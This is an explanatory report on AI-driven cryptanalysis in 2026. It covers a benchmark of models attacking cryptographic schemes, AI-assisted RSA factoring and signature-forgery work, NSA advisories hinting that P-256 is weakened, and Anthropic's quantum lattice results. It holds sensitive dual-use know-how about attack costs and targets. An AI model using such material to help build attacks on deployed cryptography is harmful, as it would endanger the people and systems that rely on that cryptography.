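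In each task, the model receives the method's source code and must write a program that wins a formally defined contest, such as recovering a key or forging a message. A separate system holds the secrets, and the program must win again against fresh keys, so no human needs to judge whether the attack works. If guessing would win a contest half the time, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts.

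Tier 1 consists of 49 methods with known practical attacks. Tier 2 has 142 methods for which the researchers found no published attack fast enough to run as a Tier 1 task. The models attack each Tier 2 method at full strength and in three weakened versions. Tier 3 is a challenge set of seven well-known ciphers, including AES and ChaCha. Each is reduced to a number of rounds at which a theoretical attack exists but would take more than 2^60 operations. AES, for example, is reduced to seven rounds.

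The researchers tested five models and gave each one two attempts at every task. The table shows the share of tasks that each model broke in Tiers 1 and 2.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, easy version | Medium | Hard | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
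| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

The Tier 1 scores are hard to interpret because the attacks are public and a model may remember them. One task provides a partial check, because cryptographers published the efficient attack on its target, a Korean post-quantum signature scheme called AIMer, in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack applies when the scheme is misused so that one secret produces many outputs under different public settings. The secret is harder to find from fewer outputs. The simpler of the two published methods needs about 109 outputs. Mythos 5 and an older model, Opus 4.7, found the secret from 25, which is good evidence that they reasoned beyond what they could recall. No model succeeded with 15 or rediscovered the stronger published method, so the models still fell short of the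 human specialists.

In Tier 2, the five models together broke 14 methods at full strength, but only two of the methods, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in the design itself. In ten cases, the model exploited a bug in the program that accompanied the method, and a correct program would have resisted the attack. In the other two, LIMA and DAGS, the written specification left out a safety requirement, so a program could follow it faithfully and still be insecure.

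SpoC is a scheme for encrypting data on small devices. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same way to recover its full 128-bit key from only two requests to the target. Earlier public attacks had worked only on weakened or smaller versions. KINDI is a post-quantum encryption scheme whose designers had published a proof that it could safely omit a computationally intensive check. The proof contained an error, which Mythos 5 exploited to recover the secret key. As far as the researchers know, nobody had reported either flaw before.

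Neither scheme won its competition, so these breaks do not endanger a current standard. Rejected candidates get much less scrutiny than winners, so an undiscovered flaw in SpoC is far less surprising than one in AES would be. The KINDI result has wider implications because designers and standards bodies rely on published proofs to decide what to trust, and a model can now find an error that human reviewers missed in such a proof.

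The models had far less success as the weakened versions became stronger. Mythos 5 broke 38 of the easy versions by genuine cryptanalysis but only about eight of the hard ones, and the other models each broke about one hard version. Some of the remaining wins exploited mistakes the researchers had made in weakening a method, so they are not evidence about the security of the original.

In most failed tasks, the model identified the right weakness or type of attack but ran out of time before producing a working program. For example, no model broke SIKE, even though the attack on it is public. More time and better programming should therefore raise some of these scores, even without better mathematical insight.

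The researchers could not evaluate GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work, and they had access to Mythos 5 only through their collaborators at Anthropic. GLM-5.2 ranked last, but its weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without a company's permission.

### RSA with 1024-bit keys

RSA is much older than HAWK, and researchers have studied its underlying problem, factoring, for decades. The fastest known way to factor a large RSA key on an ordinary computer is the number field sieve. The amount of computation it requires grows quickly with the length of the key.

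*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's Stephen Weis used Claude in September 2026 to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs). The software factored RSA-896, a public challenge number of 896 bits, in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years of computing, equivalent to roughly 1,100 chips running for that time. The record came 16 days after the previous one, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes the record to coordinating computing capacity rather than to a new algorithm.

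On 6 November, Google DeepMind announced two results on 1024-bit keys. NIST has long prohibited making new signatures with keys this short, although it still allows checking old signatures. Dj Dvijotham and Abhradeep Thakurta led the work with two outside experts, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé, and AI agents did much of it under their guidance.

Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that DeepMind's agents repeated a signature-forgery attack using about 3.5 times less computation than an earlier demonstration. The attacker never learns the private key but gets a signing device to sign data of the attacker's choosing, then uses the answers to forge a signature the device never made. Another group had demonstrated such an attack in September on a 1024-bit test key, using 1,380 core-years (years of work by one processor core),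 while DeepMind's agents used 391. Two agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments, with no manual debugging. The computation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, compared with five months for the earlier experiment. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation.

The attack also needs about four billion signatures from the target device. DeepMind used a software simulation of such a device and did not attack any real system. The team estimates that factoring the same key directly would take between 500,000 and a million core-years. If a device would answer four billion requests, forgery therefore takes less than a thousandth of the computation that factoring would.

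Many signing standards add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it, partly to prevent forgery. DeepMind found that padding gives no extra protection against this attack once the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. Forgery is harder if the attacker controls only a short fingerprint of 32 bytes, but the team estimates that its new method is about 1,600 times better than the previous best for 1024-bit keys. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) stresses that this figure is calculated rather than measured, and Antipov adds that nobody has yet run the method on keys of a realistic size. The attack doesn't apply to a device that computes the fingerprint itself, because the attacker then can't choose what goes into the block.

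The other result reduces the work needed to factor many keys of the same length. Bernstein and Lange (2014) had already shown in *Batch NFS* that, under the usual assumptions about the number field sieve, an attacker with many targets can share some of the work between them and so do less per key. The DeepMind agents found a method, so far only theoretical, that should reduce the work for each additional 1024-bit key by a further factor of about 30. The shared preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key, so the method helps only an attacker who wants to break many.

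Longer keys are safe from both results because the gains are small compared with the added difficulty of factoring them. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, a 2048-bit key is about a billion times harder to factor than a 1024-bit one. Factoring a single 2048-bit key would therefore take around 10^15 core-years, and a 30-fold speedup would still leave around 3 × 10^13. DeepMind considers keys of 2048 bits or more secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). The risk is to companies whose old equipment still signs with 1024-bit keys, especially if outsiders can choose what it signs.

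AI has also reduced the estimated resources needed for an attack that would require a quantum computer. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to design a more efficient quantum circuit for factoring a 2048-bit key. The circuit needs about 2,400 error-corrected quantum bits and fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive basic steps of a quantum computation. No existing machine could run this circuit, so RSA is no weaker today, but a future quantum computer would need fewer steps to break a key of this size.

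### A proof about the number field sieve

On 25 November, Google published six mathematics papers by Cogentic, its system of AI agents running on the Gemini 4 model. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people supplied only the initial prompt. The main result was about factoring. It appeared amid rumours that an AI company had found a fast way to break RSA, and many readers assumed the papers were their source.

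Cogentic proved how long a known type of method takes to factor a number. Cryptographers had long had an estimate of the number field sieve's running time that agreed well with experience, but it depended on unproved assumptions about how certain numbers behave. The best bound proved without such assumptions dated from 1992 and was much worse.

Mathematicians describe these running times with the expression L[a], which for a number N grows roughly as

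exp(c (ln N)^a (ln ln N)^(1−a)),

where c is a constant. If a were 1, the time would grow exponentially with the number of digits, and if a were 0, it would grow only as a fixed power of that number, which would be disastrous for RSA. The 1992 bound has a = 1/2. The estimate for the number field sieve has a = 1/3, and Cogentic proved a bound of that form.

For a 2048-bit key, ignoring the smaller terms, the 1992 bound comes to about 2^146 steps and the usual estimate for the number field sieve to about 2^117, roughly half a billion times fewer. The new proof does not make RSA weaker, because it contains nothing that would speed up an attack and the people who set key lengths had used the lower estimate all along. They assumed that attackers would use the fastest method whether or not anyone had proved its speed. Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet company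 Ledger, said in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) that the recommended key lengths have the same basis as before.

### Does AI threaten only the code?

The claim is now false. The designers' code for HAWK and SpoC was correct, but both schemes had a mathematical weakness. The LEA attack is an equally clear counterexample because it targets a reduced version of the cipher itself and can be tested on a desktop computer.

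The claim is still partly right about where AI will do most of its damage, though. Ten of the 14 full-strength breaks in CryptanalysisBench came from bugs in code. The September factoring record and the measured gain against RSA signatures came mostly from better engineering, which AI can apply to any known attack. Someone who wants to steal a model's weights would still be better off looking for a flaw in the company's software than spending $100,000 on attacking its ciphers.

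The formal definitions of computational security don't need to change, because they already cover every attacker with limited computing time, including an AI system. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points this out and locates the problem in the hardness assumptions, which may become less credible as the search for attacks improves. The case for an assumption rests on failed attempts to refute it. If a model can make such an attempt in a week, the case for methods that survive becomes stronger, and relying on methods that few people have examined becomes riskier.

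Green saw an advantage in the timing, because AI can expose weak post-quantum schemes while standards bodies are still choosing among new ones and before the world depends on them. He allowed for two exceptions in the passage that Willison (2026) quotes. AI might undermine all of the hard problems, or we might live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible. Symmetric ciphers and signatures could survive in that world. Reviewers have already begun to use AI on other candidates. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) cites Markku-Juhani Saarinen's report on the first week of AI cryptanalysis of China's proposed NGCC algorithms.

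### Which methods have held

No published AI result weakens full AES, or full SHA-2 or SHA-3, the standard families of hash functions. Anthropic's small gain against a hash standard was on SHA-1, which cryptographers had already abandoned. Ordinary computers have not broken RSA with 2048-bit keys either. The anonymous tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed it as unbroken on 1 December and estimated that a 2048-bit key was about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit record.

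For AES, this is fairly strong evidence. The model worked on it for days, and its attack on seven rounds still needed an impossible amount of data. Attacking six rounds took 2^40 operations and attacking seven took 2^100, which suggests that the last three rounds add a lot of protection. The evidence for SHA-2 and SHA-3 is weaker, because companies are more likely to publish successful attacks than failed ones, and outsiders can't tell how hard anyone has tried. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also made cryptographic findings that they have not released.

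Less prominent ciphers have had less scrutiny, and some have small security margins. The best theoretical attacks reach 7.5 of ChaCha's 20 rounds, but 29 of the 31 rounds of Present-80, an international standard for small devices. An improvement as large as the one Mythos Preview made against LEA would matter far more against a cipher like Present-80 than against AES.

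## What is known about the weaknesses that AI companies reported privately?

The attacks described so far are public, so other cryptographers can check them. In the first week of December 2026, the US government and two AI companies acknowledged that AI had found further weaknesses, which they have not described. The official statements are short and name no algorithm. A few people say they were told more. Everything else said about these weaknesses has been deduced, much of it from a checklist in an NSA advisory.

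### From rumour to announcement

On 30 November, while rumours of a fast way to break RSA were still circulating, WIRED magazine tried to correct them in a post reproduced in Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). WIRED wrote that Anthropic was about to publish research, but that the work seemed to affect systems meant for post-quantum cryptography and not the encryption in wide use today. Anthropic released the research, a set of papers on lattices, the same day.

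Two days later the NSA told the owners of National Security Systems, which handle classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its press release, which Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes at length, gave a new reason. AI companies had reported new findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". (The US government now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people write AI.)

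The same day, the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, issued a second, calmer statement. They had consulted the companies and judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, endorsed the government's advice that night.

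On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said this appears to refer to the published lattice papers, in which case NIST has not commented on the private findings. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST also said it was reviewing its "quantum-vulnerable" standards and would soon bring forward the dates for retiring them. Both RSA and elliptic curves are quantum-vulnerable, so the phrase does not help identify the problem.

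The fullest account is the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. These are weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, not programming errors, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

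On 2 December, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the government's warning referred to Anthropic's lattice research. In their statement, the companies confirmed that it referred to the private discoveries and that the lattice papers are unrelated.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government have said which standards are affected, or whether the discoveries weaken them or defeat them completely. The official wording would fit an attack that will stay out of reach for decades, or one that only a rich government could afford today. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda suggested that "immediate and widespread" might mean the latter, an attack that is barely practical and too expensive for most organisations. The companies' later phrase, "an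 immediate threat to the public", does not rule out such an attack either. This matters for AI companies in particular because a state might spend a great deal to attack a frontier model. RAND's strongest class of attacker has $1 billion for a single operation.

### What people say they were told

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed on 2 December that his company knew more than it could publish. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote in the post that Tsai reproduces. His advice on what to replace was to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

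Prince soon softened the message. Kelley (2026), in *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a follow-up in which he wrote "We're not doomed" and added that the researchers had been responsible and there was time. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, describes another post as a retreat to "follow the NSA guidelines".

UK cybersecurity officials independently confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in current use, according to a 3 December report in The Register that Tsai quotes. They saw "no immediate threat" and did not name an algorithm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the responsible agency, changed its advice little and referred organisations to the migration timetable it had published in 2025.

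Only one of these second-hand accounts names a target. The security writer Bruce Schneier added a note to *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) saying that a "reliable source" had told him P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Schneier did not know the details and stressed that he meant "broken" in the cryptographer's sense, which does not require a practical attack. The source also said that other methods were safe for now. This is the most specific claim anyone has made under their own name, but it rests on one anonymous source. Many in the field were already guessing P-256 when Schneier wrote, so the source might have been repeating that guess.

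### The case that elliptic curves are affected

An elliptic-curve system does its arithmetic with the points of a particular curve, which can be public. A well-chosen curve has a security level of about half its size in bits against the best published attacks, so P-256 has a level of 128 bits and P-384 has 192. Curve25519, designed outside NIST, is about the same size as P-256. Its signature scheme, Ed25519, is the usual form of EdDSA.

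On 2 December, Valsorda (2026) argued in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that curves of about 256 bits are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda inferred that there is an attack that runs on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and the NSA did not mention the large advance in quantum computers that would make a new quantum algorithm a significant threat.

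The main evidence is a list in the NSA's technical advisory, which told operators to record which algorithms they use and to look especially for ones the agency has not approved. Its examples were DSA (an old signature method), elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521, EdDSA, outdated settings for Diffie–Hellman key exchange, and pairing-based cryptography, a specialised use of elliptic curves. Hardly anyone still uses DSA or the old Diffie–Hellman settings on the web. That leaves P-256, Ed25519 and pairings, and most pairing-based systems, like the other two, rely on a group of about 256 bits.

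The list does not include RSA, but elsewhere in the advisory the NSA accepts 3072-bit RSA and P-384 for the root keys at the top of a chain of trust. A footnote also allows 2048-bit RSA where older equipment needs it.

| Method | Usual security level | Among the NSA's examples to look for? | Accepted as a stopgap for root keys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 128 bits | Yes | No |
| Ed25519 | About 128 bits | Yes | No |
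| P-384 | 192 bits | No | Yes |
| RSA-2048 | 112 bits | No | Only for older equipment |
| RSA-3072 | 128 bits | No | Yes |

Valsorda also noticed that the NSA had changed its policy on hybrid key exchange, which combines an older method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. The agency had always recommended against hybrids, but it now allows a hybrid of Curve25519 and the post-quantum standard ML-KEM, which is already widely available. Valsorda took this as a sign that the agency is in a hurry.

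### How much the checklist can prove

Most of the pattern in the table has an ordinary explanation. Hurst notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the agency would probably have listed the same choices whether or not anyone had found a new attack. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) summarises a similar objection from the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved suite a decade ago, so leaving it out again is weak evidence of anything new. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe any of the flagged methods as broken.

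These objections work for P-256 alone, but less well for the comparison with RSA-2048, which the security developer Matthew Garrett found odd. RSA-2048 isn't on the approved list either, and by NIST's usual ratings it is weaker than P-256. Yet the NSA did not give it as an example of what to look for, and even permits it in some cases. Garrett (2026) offers two explanations in *What do we do with keys?*. Perhaps some old systems can handle nothing better than RSA-2048, while the NSA knows of none that can handle P-256 but not P-384. Or perhaps P-256 is now weaker than RSA-2048.

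Garrett points out, as a partial counterexample to the first, innocent explanation, that most security chips more than a couple of years old can store a computer's keys only for RSA-2048 and P-256. But those chips could still fall back on RSA-2048, so the NSA would not need a separate exception for P-256, and the counterexample does not rule out the innocent explanation.

Browser makers have supplied better evidence. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, usually through an intermediate key. Anyone who can forge an intermediate key's signatures can impersonate any website, whereas forging a single site's signatures only allows impersonating that site. Google's Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to int08h, but Garrett notes that it will still trust RSA-2048 intermediate keys. Mozilla, which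 makes Firefox, has also announced a move away from P-256.

Garrett takes Chrome's different treatment of the two as a reason to think P-256 is now the weaker one. Garrett also tentatively infers that P-256 remains stronger than RSA-1024, because Chrome still accepts P-256 keys for individual sites but not RSA-1024 keys. This second inference is shakier, because a browser maker might tolerate a doubtful key where the damage would be limited to one site. Google also may not have acted on inside knowledge, since it announced the change the day after the NSA's warning and may have been following it.

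In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has written about network security for decades, reached much the same conclusion as Valsorda. Bellovin thinks an AI system has found an algorithm "about good enough to threaten these curves", and he isn't surprised that larger curves survive, since key length has always mattered. But he was working from Valsorda's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent analyses would be.

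Bellovin's more useful point is that the NSA has secrets it wants to protect for 75 years or more, and an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it decades later. A weakness can therefore be urgent for the NSA long before it threatens ordinary consumer data. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, also thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. In Soghoian's summary, Joyce sees a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. This is an objection to panic more than to Valsorda's deduction, because P-256 could have lost a good part of its security level and still be impractical to attack this year.

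P-256 probably provides less than its intended 128 bits of security. The checklist would be weak evidence by itself, but Schneier's source and Chrome's treatment of RSA-2048 also support this conclusion. The evidence against Curve25519 is weaker. The NSA flagged EdDSA, and int08h mentions one anonymous source who named the curve, but Garrett's suspicion depends on the weakness affecting elliptic curves in general, not just those that NIST standardised. Nobody who knows how much security P-256 has lost has published a figure, and Garrett admits to having "no idea whatsoever" what an attack on it would cost.

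### Conflicting statements about RSA

Prince's advice to assume that RSA is affected is hard to reconcile with the NSA's willingness to let people keep using it. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, compared the two readings on 3 December, when the headlines were most alarming.

Most of the evidence suggests that RSA is unaffected. Valsorda emphasised that the NSA was "*not* calling out RSA", though he would treat RSA only as a stopgap. Bellovin inferred that AI systems have either made no progress on factoring or proved that it is hard, which would itself be remarkable. Schneier's source said that things other than P-256 were safe for now. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* for the claim that the discovery does not affect RSA.

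Prince may not have meant to contradict any of this. Quantum computers will eventually force the replacement of both RSA and elliptic curves, so "assume anything that uses RSA" makes sense as advice on what to replace, even if only one of them has a new weakness. Prince's later recommendation to follow the NSA's guidelines is consistent with this reading, since they accept RSA-3072 for now. Still, Prince had been briefed, and most of the people reassuring everyone about RSA had not. The companies could easily have ruled out a new weakness in RSA in their joint statement of 5 December, but they did not.

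### The dispute over secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that withholding the methods gives them more time. But they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs", so they do not expect the secret to last. Both companies are strengthening safeguards in their models to stop users from developing attacks on widely used cryptography.

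Soghoian objects that the public can learn so little about a problem in systems everyone uses. NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptographic standards, published only one vague statement, did so late, and did not link to it from its home page. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Academic cryptographers have mostly kept quiet. Soghoian understands that those who have seen the findings are sworn to secrecy, and they risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they speak.

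Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. He compares it to fixing the Y2K date bug without the years of planning and testing. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use, which only people with access to classified information could answer. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks the process is biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

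The criticism applies more strongly to withholding the names of the affected algorithms than to withholding the methods. Publishing a working method would help attackers immediately, while most defenders would need months or years to replace their systems. Naming the algorithms would also help attackers somewhat by showing them where to search, but the NSA's checklist has already directed everyone to the same 256-bit curves. Without the names, defenders have to guess which of their systems to fix first.

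There is also debate about whether the research should continue. On 30 November The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. The report, which int08h quotes, listed factoring, discrete logarithms (the type of problem behind elliptic curves), lattice problems and the testing of logical formulas. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Schneier thought the instruction would help for a few months, until openly available models caught up.

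A Reuters report of 6 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, according to one of them, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, had argued in *Fortune* two days earlier that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their joint statement and added that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". If the Reuters report is right, both companies were defending research they had largely suspended. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months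 to the pause, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that weekend that code-breaking research is a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. The NSA is considering rules that would go much further than a pause. People in the AI industry might need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own results. Soghoian replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a second objection, that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The agency both breaks codes to gather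 intelligence and protects American systems, so seeing new attacks first would help it do both.

The US government has tried to control cryptography before, treating strong encryption software as a munition in the 1990s. The engineer Phil Karn found that he could export a printed book of cryptographic code but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. The government relaxed the rules in 2000. Reuters could not establish whether the new proposals would become formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

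## Would post-quantum encryption remove the danger?

The official response to the private findings was to urge everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography sooner. The new methods avoid the mathematics behind RSA and elliptic curves, so neither the newly found weaknesses nor the known quantum attacks apply to them. But every public-key method, including these, relies on the assumption that nobody can solve a particular problem quickly, so adopting them replaces one such assumption with another.

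NIST's two main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The security of both depends on lattice problems being hard to solve, so a fast enough algorithm for this one family of problems could break both.

### What a lattice problem is

To break ML-KEM, an attacker has to solve a set of equations whose results are slightly wrong, a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 5, and the arithmetic wraps round at 17 as a clock's does at 12. Then 4x + 9y is 6, and 11x + 2y is 9. The key's owner adds a small random error to each result and publishes 4x + 9y ≈ 7 and 11x + 2y ≈ 8.

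School algebra would recover x and y if the equations had no errors. But each step that combines equations also combines and enlarges their errors, and with many unknowns the errors become large enough to hide the answer. An attacker could solve this example by trying all 289 pairs, but ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, has 512 unknowns and wraps round at 3,329.

Geometrically, each possible secret, together with the exact results it would give, is a point on a lattice, a regular grid in about a thousand dimensions. The published values mark a spot close to one of those points, and finding the secret means finding that point.

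In an unstructured lattice scheme, the coefficients (4, 9, 11 and 2 in the example) are all independent random numbers. A system of 512 equations with 512 unknowns has 262,144 of them. ML-KEM-512 arranges its coefficients in four square blocks. Within a block, each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. The first row of 256 numbers therefore determines the block, and 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 coefficients. Cryptographers call the width of a block its degree, n, and the number of blocks along each side the rank, k. ML-KEM-512 has n = 256 and k = 2.

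This structure makes keys smaller and computation faster. FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured scheme, has a public key of about 9.6 kilobytes at its lowest security level, compared with 0.8 kilobytes for ML-KEM-512. But an attacker could also exploit the structure. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that until recently the most practical attacks ignored it, and so took as long on structured lattices as on unstructured ones.

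### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, all produced by an internal research version of Claude. It had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. According to *人类最强加密防线被破解？*, from the Chinese newsletter 每日天使 (2026), the papers total 541 pages and contain 132 main theorems, which the proof-checking program Lean verified.

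The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems, including some versions of the one behind ML-KEM. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, saw the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, apart from smaller factors, as

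n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is an expression that grows like a fixed power of the rank. If k stays fixed, the running time is quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n, such as n³, but far more slowly than 2^n. The table shows the difference for the simplest quasi-polynomial formula, with logarithms to base 2.

| n | n³ | n^(log n) | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
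| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1024 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^65536 |

The algorithm is much slower than the table suggests, because the simplest formula omits large factors in the exponent. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would need. Even under assumptions that favoured the attacker, the estimate was far above 2^1000 for both ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the signature standard. NIST meant ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES-128, so improvements would have to cut the attack's exponent at least eightfold before it threatened that level of security. By comparison, the quantum circuit that language models helped to design for breaking RSA-2048 needs fewer than 2^30 of its most resource-intensive steps.

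Raising the security level of ML-KEM or ML-DSA also does little to help the attack. The attack's advantage appears as n increases, but both standards keep n at 256 and increase k instead. FN-DSA, a third lattice scheme that NIST has selected, uses larger blocks, of 512 or 1,024, but Ryan points out that these are still much smaller than the attack requires.

The other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured schemes, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured schemes can resist quantum computers. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the models searched for attacks. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent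 on each.

Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". CIRG wrote that the attack "falls far short of compromising" the current standards. These statements are compatible because Aaronson was describing what happens as n grows without limit, while CIRG was describing the keys people use. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that Anthropic had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run, but still ranked them among the strongest public-key methods available.

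CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether improvements will ever make real keys easier to break. Past algorithms have gone both ways. The number field sieve began as a method for factoring numbers of a special form, and in the 1990s it overtook older methods for factoring general numbers. But the theoretically fastest ways to multiply matrices have been useless in practice since the 1980s. Some claimed attacks on lattices have been wrong. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* describes one from the summer of 2026 that would have been even stronger than Anthropic's. By 15 August three researchers had proved that no repair to the analysis could make Simon's algorithm work.

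CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because delay would prolong the use of systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. It advises users to choose the highest security level that each application can support. It also recommends that NIST standardise more schemes with different designs, even if they are less efficient. Efficiency is a weak reason to choose structured lattices for links between an AI company's own buildings, since nine extra kilobytes hardly matter when the connection then carries terabytes of weights.

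### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, five weeks before the lattice papers appeared. Anthropic posted a separate refutation the next day, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026).

These logical formulas, known as 3-SAT, are lists of conditions with at most three variables in each. The hypothesis held that the exponent in the time needed to test them always grows in proportion to n, the number of variables. In both companies' algorithms, the exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time is subexponential. Both algorithms can also count the variable settings that satisfy a formula.

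A faster method for solving logical formulas can lead to faster attacks on encryption, because a computer can rewrite the search for a key as a formula. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), dated 21 November, presents an attack of this kind on some structured lattice problems. ChatGPT wrote the paper, with many prompts from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The attack would run in slightly subexponential time on an ordinary computer if a theorem taken from the earlier papers holds.

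OpenAI's algorithm has no effect on real keys because, as Szeider showed, it is only exhaustive search on any formula that a computer could store. Smart's document therefore finds no key size at which the new attack would outperform existing ones in practice.

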